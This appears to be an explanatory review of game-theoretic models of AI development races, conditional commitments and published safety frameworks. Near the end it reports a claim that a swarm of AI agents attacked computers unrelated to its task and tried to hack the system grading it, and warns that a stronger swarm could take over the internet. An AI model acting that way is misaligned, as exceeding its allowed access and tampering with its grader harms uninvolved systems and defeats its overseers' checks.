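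The ceiling is the point at which a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival were frozen at the same level of capability. Suppose both firms are still active there and one stops. The other then weighs the growth in its profits from continuing alone against the hazard it would create, and it stops too. Each firm knows this, so each can end the race by stopping first. Competition still carries the technology further than it would otherwise go, but there is a limit. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival had never begun development would stop after about 1.9 units of development, and the ceiling is at about 3.5.

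Firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have more options than those in *Racing to Ruin* because they can resume after a pause, yet they can end up racing for ever. This is partly because a rival has no reason to treat a temporary slowdown as the end of the race. But the two models also make different assumptions about danger, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of irreversibility. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops permanently is completely safe once its rival stops too, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms that pause far above the safety threshold remain in danger.

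### Developing in stages

In staged development, a firm advances to a set level of capability, stops until safety work reaches a set standard, and then advances again. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse such a plan, but their formulas can show when firms would keep to one. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, suppose that both firms pause for 0.1 units of time while the threshold moves ahead of them, race for 0.1 units until they reach it, and then repeat. They never exceed the threshold, so they are never in danger. The pauses delay their growth, which reduces the value of the plan at the start of each pause from 0.4 to 0.390. If any departure from the plan leads to perpetual racing, neither firm gains by departing at any point.

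The same plan fails if each pause and each race lasts 0.5 units. At the start of a pause, following the plan is worth 0.359, more than the 0.345 from racing. But halfway through the pause, the safety threshold is well ahead of the firms, so a firm that broke the plan could race for some time before the danger began. Breaking the plan is then worth 0.406, compared with 0.388 for keeping to it. No harsher punishment could fix this, because a firm can always secure the racing payoff. Many short stages are therefore easier to sustain than a few long ones, at least if everyone can see where the safety threshold is. In a real race, somebody would have to judge at each checkpoint whether safety work had met the standard, and the firms could disagree.

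The threshold in this model also rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. This is a large omission because the usual argument for a pause is that it gives researchers time to make AI safer, and a firm that pauses could move staff and computing power to safety research. A higher rate would favour pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, so racing stops being an equilibrium. Each firm would have some reason to do this research, but it would also prefer to leave the work to its rival, because the threshold protects both equally. If the hazard instead grows in proportion to distance, a racing equilibrium can survive even when g is close to 1, because racing firms then move away from the threshold only slowly.

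In Gan's (2026) model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a developer can use computing power to produce safety knowledge. The danger comes from having a model of a given capability in use (state hazard) and from training a stronger one (step hazard). A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. If the developer continues its safety research during the pause, the state hazard falls as knowledge accumulates. If it uses all its computing power to serve customers, the state hazard still falls, but more slowly, because Gan assumes that half of the usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

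The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with half of the developer's computing power going to capability research and 5% to safety research. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe over that period are judgement-based estimates that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

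Gan proposes a plan called learn-then-replay. The developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research, then repeats the capability research it would have done at full speed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it has four times as much, and it can repeat the original research with one eighth of the total instead of one half. Most of the rest can go to further safety research. The delay therefore doesn't grow, while the extra safety research continues throughout development.

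The aim is to keep the monthly hazard below roughly 1% without reaching any capability level more than 12 months late. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times this ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months of all the developer's computing power, and the total is at least 17.2 months. At most 30 months are available, so the aim is impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes. The productivity that learn-then-replay needs is within 21% of this minimum. At the lowest productivity for which it works, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe and loses 13% of the value of five years of customer services, including all the value from the first two years.

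A company with competitors may be unwilling to give up two years of service. The model cannot test this because it uses a 12-month deadline in place of a rival. Gan chose 12 months because the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country's closest rival would need about a year to catch up. A real rival might speed up if it saw the leader stop, or it might stop too.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reintroduces competition under similar assumptions about hazard. Three labs compete for a commercial prize, and each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. They finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. If one lab adopts the slower share alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way. But each lab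 chooses its share only once, so it cannot threaten to speed up if another does, and that threat is what makes pacing sustainable for Fudenberg and Koh's firms. Each lab's safety effort is also fixed. A model in which several labs could revise their speed and invest in safety would combine the strengths of these papers, but it would be much harder to solve.

### Deploying before the technology is safe

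A developer that has built a risky system can also wait before using it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when a state would deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, from level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. At level 3, a state can deploy without risk and is sure to succeed if it gets the chance.

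Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth −1. Two tied states that both wait for level 3 have an even chance of winning, so each expects −e/2. Suppose one instead deploys the weaker version. This ends the race with probability w, in either a win or a disaster, and the probability of disaster is δ. The state gains ew/2 from its lower chance of losing and loses δ from the risk of disaster, so it deploys early if ew/2 is greater than δ. With an enmity of 0.3, a 50% chance of ending the race and a 5% chance of disaster, the gain is 0.075 and the loss is 0.05, so waiting is not an equilibrium.

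Safety research can also backfire in the model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Their choices depend on the risk of disaster from each deployment of the most powerful version.

- Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything unless the laggard catches up or one of them reaches level 3. If they are tied at level 2, both deploy the weaker version.
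- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, but both deploy the most powerful version if they are tied.
- Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version immediately.

Solving the model for this example shows that cutting the risk of each such deployment from 25% to 15% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 16%. Even cutting the risk almost to 5% would leave the overall chance slightly higher than before. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It can also occur in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. With the values used above, firms tied on the threshold can pace safely when the constant hazard is 1.1, but cannot do so permanently when it is 0.4. Research that lowers the danger of going past the threshold can therefore encourage racing, while research that makes the threshold rise faster favours restraint.

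A state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard deploys it at once, because it expects to lose otherwise. After catching up, it could achieve the same capability more safely. If enmity is low or the laggard's technology is poor, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns with more than two states, and also when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

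These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several, so real states might do worse. Waiting is also a weaker form of restraint than a pause because it delays only deployment. Both states keep learning at the same fixed rate, and neither can slow its research, spend more on safety or agree with the other on when to deploy.

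## Commitments that depend on what the rival does

A developer that promises to restrain itself whatever its rival does gives the rival no reason to do the same. If A made this promise in the two-by-two race, B would race and A would get 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes the general point that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

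A developer could instead make a conditional commitment, a binding plan whose content depends on what the other player does or has committed to do. In an if-then commitment, by contrast, a company pledges to add protections or delay work once a model reaches a stated capability.

### Adding "match" to the two-by-two race

Suppose each developer has a third strategy, "match", which means restraining if the rival also chooses match and racing otherwise. The developers still choose once and at the same time.

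| | B restrains | B races | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A matches** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Match earns the same as racing against a rival that restrains or races, but 3 instead of 1 against a rival that matches, so it weakly dominates racing. If both developers choose match, each gets 3, and either would drop to 1 by racing or to 0 by restraining unconditionally. Mutual match is therefore an equilibrium even though the race happens only once. The grim triggers in earlier sections needed a longer race, because a developer had to see a betrayal before it could respond.

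Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, because a developer facing a racer gets 1 whether it races or matches and so gains nothing by switching. But even a tiny chance that the rival will choose match makes match the better choice. In RAND's coordination game, by contrast, a country had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would show restraint before restraint made sense.

Mutual racing becomes more stable if choosing match has even a small cost. If legal work and audits lower the payoff from match by 0.2, a developer that switches from racing to match while its rival keeps racing loses 0.2. A developer that expects its rival either to race or to match should then choose match only if it thinks the rival is more than 10% likely to match.

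### Commitments that refer to each other

The wording of a promise to match a rival matters because two such promises can fit more than one outcome, or none. If each developer promised to do whatever the other did, they could keep their promises by both restraining or both racing. If A promised to copy B while B promised to do the opposite of A, no outcome would fit. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. They can't both keep their promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

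In 1971 Nigel Howard tried to avoid this problem with an endless hierarchy of rules, in which those at each level respond to the rules one level below. Kalai and colleagues found a simpler solution. Each player chooses a commitment device, which selects the player's action based on the other player's device. A device can respond to the other device but not to the action the other device selects. Match meets this requirement because A's device depends only on whether B has chosen match.

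In one example, a divorcing couple can hire lawyers. A "flexible" lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse who has no lawyer. Each spouse does best to hire a flexible lawyer, so they settle cooperatively.

### The commitment folk theorem

The theorem covers any game with two players and finitely many actions. For each such game, there is a set of commitment devices with which every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs is the result of some Nash equilibrium. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players could get it, on average, from some lottery over their combinations of actions. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did, which is 1 in the two-by-two race. The devices are voluntary, so a player can play the original game without committing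 to anything.

The theorem also allows outcomes other than mutual restraint. Suppose A always restrains, while B restrains 40% of the time and races the other 60%. A gets 1.2 on average and B gets 3.6. This can be an equilibrium because if A refuses the deal, B's device races every time and A gets at most 1.

To reach such outcomes, each player submits three things: a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposed lotteries are identical, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. For example, if A submits 0.8 and B submits 0.5, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.4, so under the unequal deal both restrain. Neither player can rig the draw, because if one player picks a number at random, the result is random whatever the other submits. If the proposed lotteries differ, both players use their fallback action, which here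 is to race.

Lotteries are most useful when one side has to give up. In another of the paper's games, two players get 2 each if both fight, but one gets 10 if the other gives up. If a fair draw decides who gives up, each player gets 5 on average.

No commitment device can leave a player with a lower payoff than it can secure alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can secure more by racing at low hazards than it would get from permanent pacing, so conditional commitments could not sustain permanent pacing either.

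The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. Each device must bind its owner completely and read the other device exactly, and both players must know the payoffs and which devices are available. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open who would supply them. With more than two players, the result still holds if the others can coordinate to punish any player who departs from the plan.

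### Can developers read each other's commitments?

Computer programs come closest to these devices. In the program games that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code before acting. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls the resulting equilibria extremely fragile, because two programs that implement the same idea in slightly different code will defect on each other. Two companies that used such a test could end up racing because they had worded the same promise differently.

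A more robust program restrains with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its rival and copies what the rival does. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other in a chain that ends when one of the simulated programs restrains unconditionally. All the others then copy that restraint. In the two-by-two race, a program that always races would get 1 + 3ε against this one. As long as ε is below two-thirds, that is less than the 3 each side gets when both restrain, so cheating leaves a player worse off.

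Simulation is harder in races with three or more developers. If each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more, the process may never finish. A program could simulate just one rival, chosen at random, but if that rival raced, the program might be unable to determine whether it had raced first or was punishing another developer. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. They also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach some of the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs can.

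The evidence from practice is discouraging. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 tournament let programs read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. AI companies are much harder to read than short programs because their plans depend on staff, investors and contracts. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* also warns that revealing a strategy or source code may be impractical.

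Match can be A's best choice even if A doubts that B's commitment is real. Suppose B appears to have chosen match but may secretly plan to race. If A matches, it gets 3 if B's commitment is genuine and 0 if it is fake. If A races, it gets 1 either way. A should therefore match if it thinks the commitment is more than one-third likely to be genuine.

### When openness is itself a risk

The commitment folk theorem assumes that the players have no secrets from each other. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) extends it to players with private information. In the paper's main example, country 1 offers to split a territory with country 2, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point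 that country 1 could attack.

Suppose a strong country 2 would win a war with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and that fighting costs each side 0.1. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below 60%, its best offer is 0.2 of the territory. A weak country 2 accepts this offer, but a strong one expects 0.5 from fighting, so it goes to war. Admitting inspectors would not help a strong country 2, because country 1 would raise its offer to 0.5 but then attack the weak point the inspectors had revealed, leaving country 2 worse off than if it had fought.

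The countries can avoid war if country 2 admits inspectors only on condition that country 1 has committed to offer 0.6 and not to exploit the weak point. When country 2 is strong, country 1 then gets a payoff of 0.4 instead of 0.3, and country 2 gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if players can condition both their actions and their disclosures in this way, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player, given its private information, at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it.

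AI developers could face a similar problem if they could prove their restraint only by showing a rival their code or a model's parameters. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show that the conditions in their example become unnecessary if country 2 can reveal its strength without revealing its weak point. If country 2 were strong, it would then always prove it, so country 1 would take silence as a sign of weakness. For developers, a way to prove one fact without exposing the rest could replace a complicated exchange of commitments, though either solution requires proof that the rival cannot fake.

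### Races among teams that imitate success

The models so far assume that players work out their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Teams race in pairs over many rounds. A safe team gives up some payoff in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team keeps that payoff and moves at a higher speed, s. The two teams share a small benefit in every round, and whichever finishes first wins a large prize. A team that is unsafe throughout loses everything with probability p.

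In a short race, the prize matters far more than the costs and benefits along the way. The model counts average earnings per round, so an unsafe winner's earnings are multiplied by s for finishing sooner and by 1 − p for the risk of losing everything. In units of what a lone safe winner would earn per round:

- two safe teams get 1/2 each;
- an unsafe team gets (1 − p)s against a safe team, which gets nothing;
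- two unsafe teams get (1 − p)s/2 each.

Two safe teams therefore earn more than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only if a safe team earns more than an unsafe one when each meets both kinds of rival equally often. This requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, because the teams would earn more if all developed safely, but imitation leads them to develop unsafely. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and earns more. In the compliance zone, above 0.78, safe development spreads and earns more.

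The dilemma zone contains two games. At p = 0.6, an unsafe team gets 0.6 against a safe one, more than the 0.5 it would get by being safe, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.7, the unsafe team gets only 0.45, so mutual safety is an equilibrium. But a safe team still gets nothing against an unsafe one, so imitation tends to spread unsafe development.

The zone names reflect only the teams' own earnings. A race with a 30% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone at s = 1.5, even though people outside the race might reasonably want it stopped.

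Han and colleagues also include a reciprocal strategy, which plays safe in the first round and then copies the rival's previous move. In a short race, this does not change the thresholds, because the unsafe rival is already ahead when the reciprocal team responds, and the rival takes the whole prize. Reciprocity works better in long races, where the benefits from each round add up to more than the prize and one bad round does little harm. In those races, it does better than unconditional safety if unsafe teams are rarely caught, and worse if they are often caught. Adding teams widens the dilemma zone in short races, because it becomes more likely that at least one team will be unsafe and win.

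### Voluntary commitments backed by punishment

A late response is useless in a short race, so *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) lets teams make an agreement before the race starts. The agreement takes effect only if both teams accept it, and joining may reduce a team's payoff. Teams can use five strategies.

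| Strategy | Accepts an agreement? | Conduct under an agreement | Conduct without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safe, never punishes | Unsafe |
| AS-out | No | | Safe |
| AU-in | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| AU-out | No | | Unsafe |
| PS | Yes | Safe, punishes cheats | Unsafe |

PS is essentially match with a punishment attached. Two PS teams are safe and earn 0.5 each. A PS team that meets an AU-out team is unsafe, so it earns as much as its rival. If agreements reduce earnings only slightly and cheats are rare, PS therefore does better than AU-out when p is above the lower threshold of 0.33, because mutual safety then earns more than mutual recklessness. At p = 0.6, for example, two AU-out teams earn only 0.3 each.

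The simulation results are broadly consistent. AU-out is the most common strategy in the innovation zone, PS in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and AS-out at higher risks. Without the option of an agreement, punishing every unsafe team discourages risk-taking in the innovation zone if punishment is effective and takes little to carry out, and leaves too much risk-taking in the dilemma zone if punishment takes a lot to carry out.

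Agreements in this model bind a team only through the threat of punishment. A team that breaks an agreement loses 1 unit of speed, slowing from 1.5 to 0.5, but the team that punishes it slows down too. A punisher that loses 0.3 still moves at 0.7 and can win, but one that loses 1 stops, and the cheat wins. When punishing slows a team this much, AU-in teams survive by making agreements and breaking them. AS-in teams are also a weakness because they leave punishment to others.

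An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results, if its penalty is large enough. If the penalty takes away only 0.5 units of speed, a cheat moves as fast as a safe team but doesn't pay for safety, and Han and colleagues find that agreements then reduce unsafe behaviour less in the dilemma zone.

An institution also has to persuade teams to join. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, studies a more general one-shot dilemma and finds that an institution with a large enough budget does better by rewarding those who keep their commitments than by punishing those who break them. But two AI developers that both prefer to race can decline to make an agreement. Han and colleagues count this freedom as an advantage because honest risk-takers escape punishment, though it does not protect the public, which would bear much of the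 damage.

### Who would enforce an agreement

Competition law may forbid AI companies from signing a binding contract to slow down, which courts could otherwise enforce. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, American regulators or private plaintiffs could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies might need the government's involvement or a new law.

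This concern matters in practice because companies can use the same kind of commitment against their customers. Kalai and colleagues point out that when shops promise to match each other's prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy for all of them. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026 over an alleged deal to slow AI development. Smaller developers complained that a slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage.

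Those smaller developers also limit what an agreement between the leaders could achieve. WKAR reports that a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the leaders stopped completely and the institute kept up its pace, it would catch up in about six months. The leaders could agree to hold back only if every serious rival joins, but then any one of those rivals could block the agreement.

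*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) proposes a system for many countries, inspired by a compact between American states. Under the compact, states will award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined to decide the election. AI developers could similarly promise to slow down once enough others had made the same promise. They would need to set the threshold high enough that developers who hadn't joined could not make the slowdown pointless.

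### Which agreement to make

The developers have little to disagree about when the only commitment available is to match the rival. With the full range of commitment devices in the folk theorem, they also have to agree on terms, and they race if each insists on a different deal. Kalai and colleagues accept that their equilibria require a lot of coordination, which they expect people to achieve by talking first and then signing the same contract.

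Talking may not be enough, because conditional commitments can create a second race, to commit first. Suppose B visibly binds itself to the unequal deal described earlier, under which A always restrains and B races 60% of the time. A gets 1.2 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so it accepts, although it would have got 3 from mutual match. A has the same reason to bind itself to a deal that favours A. *The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post, argues that such incentives push agents to commit as early as possible, before they have thought about the consequences. If both commit to incompatible deals before either learns of the other's choice, they get 1 each.

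### Would logical decision theory be enough?

Some people think developers could cooperate without contracts or readable devices if they followed logical decision theory. Under this family of theories, an agent chooses as if it were deciding the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including in other agents who think the same way and in accurate predictions of its behaviour. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an early version because he doubted that two highly intelligent agents who knew each other well would have to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* offers some support, arguing that two readable strategies with similar rules for conditional cooperation will recognise each other and cooperate.

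In an AI race, the proposal is for each developer to slow down now and plan to share the future if it wins. The winner's superintelligence would work out whether the loser would have done the same, and would give it a share only if so. A developer might fool its rival today, but it could not expect to fool a superintelligence later. Slowing down would therefore give it something to gain even if it lost. Supporters add that company leaders wouldn't need to learn the theory, because it is close to ordinary ideas of honour.

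In an online exchange about the theory, DiGiovanni objected that even players who can read each other's programs must still settle on one of many equilibria. Suppose that disaster is certain if both developers race, and that a developer racing alone wins 80% of the time. Each might race, expecting its rival to hold back and accept a 20% chance of winning over certain disaster. If both reason this way, both race. DiGiovanni also said that greater transparency makes better equilibria possible, but that he and other researchers were unsure whether small increases would help AI systems cooperate overall.

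Another objection is that the winner no longer needs anything from the loser. A superintelligence could establish that the loser deserved a share, but this would not make the winner hand one over. Supporters can answer that a sincere follower of the theory would keep its word, because its rival's restraint depended on its being an agent that would. But the rival has to decide whether to slow down before any superintelligence exists to check that sincerity, and the winning company's leaders may have changed by the time it wins.

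A promise to share the prize also gives developers less reason to slow down than it might seem. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of winning if both slow down and a 60% chance of winning safely if it races alone. If it values half the prize half as much as the whole, slowing down is worth 0.5 of the whole prize with or without sharing, and racing is worth 0.6. Sharing changes its choice only if it values half the prize at more than 0.6 of the whole, which it might if it cares more about getting a reasonable share than about getting everything.

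## If-then commitments that developers have published

The conditional commitments in the previous section depend on what a rival does. Most of the promises that AI companies have published depend instead on what the company's own models can do, so a rival can't change the outcome by behaving better.

### Karnofsky's framework

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if the protections are not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop these commitments in 2023 and described them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

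In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer may offer a model with this ability only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting such advice. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

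People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect the danger soon expect the protections soon, while those who expect it late or never expect little more than some tests. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try such commitments voluntarily and that regulators might later enforce them.

A developer cannot directly test whether an AI model could help novices build a weapon, because it would have to ask novices to build a real one. Most developers give the model easier tasks, such as biology questions, and treat a poor result as evidence that it is far from having this ability. But a model that does badly may do better with different prompts or extra tools, so testers have to work hard to bring out its best performance. A race model would need to include the choice of how much effort to put into this. A developer that wants to keep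 going has a reason to test less thoroughly, and its rivals may never find out.

### Own capability or a rival's conduct

A race model that includes Karnofsky's commitment has to track each developer's capability and protections. Under the commitment, a developer continues unless its model has reached capability X and its protections are not ready. Once the developer has reached X, its restraint does not depend on what rivals do. A rival clause adds an exception that lets the developer continue if a rival has gone ahead without protections.

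Suppose that in the two-by-two race, A has reached X without the protections, so keeping its promise means restraint. A publishes its plan, B reads it and chooses, and A then carries out the plan. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| A's published plan | If B restrains | If B races | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain whatever B does | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | Races |
| Restrain unless B races | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | Restrains |
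| Race whatever B does | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | Races |

The rival clause raises A's payoff from 0 to 3, and A never has to use it. This works only if A can respond before B's lead becomes decisive, and only if A is bound to restrain itself when B does, since A would get 4 by racing while B restrains itself.

Real promises are less certain. Suppose A restrains with probability a if B restrains and with probability b if B races. B expects 3a from restraint and 1 + 3b from racing, so it restrains only if a exceeds b by more than one third. If A restrains 90% of the time when B restrains and 50% of the time when B races, B expects 2.7 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it restrains. If the second figure were 70%, B would expect 3.1 from racing and would race. Without a rival clause, A's restraint doesn't depend on what B does, so a and b are equal and B races.

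Clauses that let a developer drop its protections in response to a rival are riskier with three developers than with two. If developer C races regardless of what the others do, A and B may both drop their protections, even though each would have kept them if the other had been its only rival.

### OpenAI's framework and its rival clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company rewrote in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. The Decoder reported that a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious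 risks.

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Karnofsky described in 2024 had a firmer rule, under which OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if it scored "high" or below with its protections in place. A "critical" score therefore meant a halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, argues that OpenAI has not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. It also argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it sets no required level of assurance.

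In the 2025 version, OpenAI writes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

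These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to use a rival's behaviour as an excuse to lower its safeguards, and they limit how far those safeguards can fall. But they also weaken the clause as a deterrent, because a rival that releases an unsafe system can expect OpenAI to respond late and mildly, or not at all, so b stays high. Outsiders can easily check the trigger because it is a public release, but this means the clause doesn't cover a rival that develops a dangerous system and keeps it for internal use.

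### Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, uses "Critical Capability Levels" as its triggers. If a model might reach one before the protections are ready, the company promises to pause deployment or development, or to adopt additional protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. A modeller would have to let Google DeepMind choose between these two responses, and a developer in a race would usually prefer more testing to a pause. The company also decides case by case which protections each level requires.

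Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework. It now centres on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work and regular Risk Reports, and an appendix sets out commitments related to competitors. According to Anthropic's log of changes, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to be independent of shareholders, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and has had to approve the reviewers. This gives people outside management a part in judging the risks. Anthropic issued five new versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

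### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy contained a much stronger promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave two reasons for narrowing its pledge, Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. The industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for, and pausing alone could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive also said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead",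 and that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

The table above supports part of this reasoning, since a developer that restrains itself whatever its rival does gets a payoff of 0. But Anthropic's main claim is about the world's safety, not its own payoff, and whether a lone pause would increase the danger depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose three developers are equally likely to finish first and only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the racing-to-the-precipice model. If the careful developer's AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the other two have a 50% chance each, the overall risk is 40%. If the careful developer drops out and the others are no more careful than before, the risk rises to 50%.

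In Gan's three-lab model, by contrast, every lab's research adds to the danger. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. However, Gan assumes all the labs make the same effort on safety, so his model cannot represent a careless lab replacing a careful leader. Anthropic's argument is stronger if the danger comes mainly from the leading lab, and if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would replace it.

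Some of the criticism concerned what the company had originally promised. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether an if-then commitment had ever implied a unilateral pause. One thought it would be strange to read Karnofsky's definition as containing an unstated exception for when other developers did not delay. Another had pointed out that Karnofsky presented the commitments mainly as a route to regulation and discussed escape clauses. Karnofsky had also warned that commitments might be too hard to enforce on every developer, so that only responsible developers would keep them.

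The two readings describe different strategies. Under the first, b is as high as a, so the rival can race without changing what Anthropic does. Under the second, racing might release Anthropic from its promise, which gives the rival some reason to hold back. A rival that could not tell which strategy Anthropic had adopted would have had trouble deciding how to respond.

### Calls to pace the frontier

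By the summer of 2026, many people inside the industry wanted to slow down, but not alone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask their employers to slow down.

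In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further. Amodei argued for acting now because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack into the system grading it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps, of which Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

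1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This step "requires industry-wide coordination", and parts of it need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. This step "requires global coordination".

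The only unconditional promise was to be open to evaluators. Amodei did not say how much Anthropic would slow down if its rivals agreed to, or what it would do if one refused, so the plan is closer to an invitation to negotiate than to a conditional commitment.

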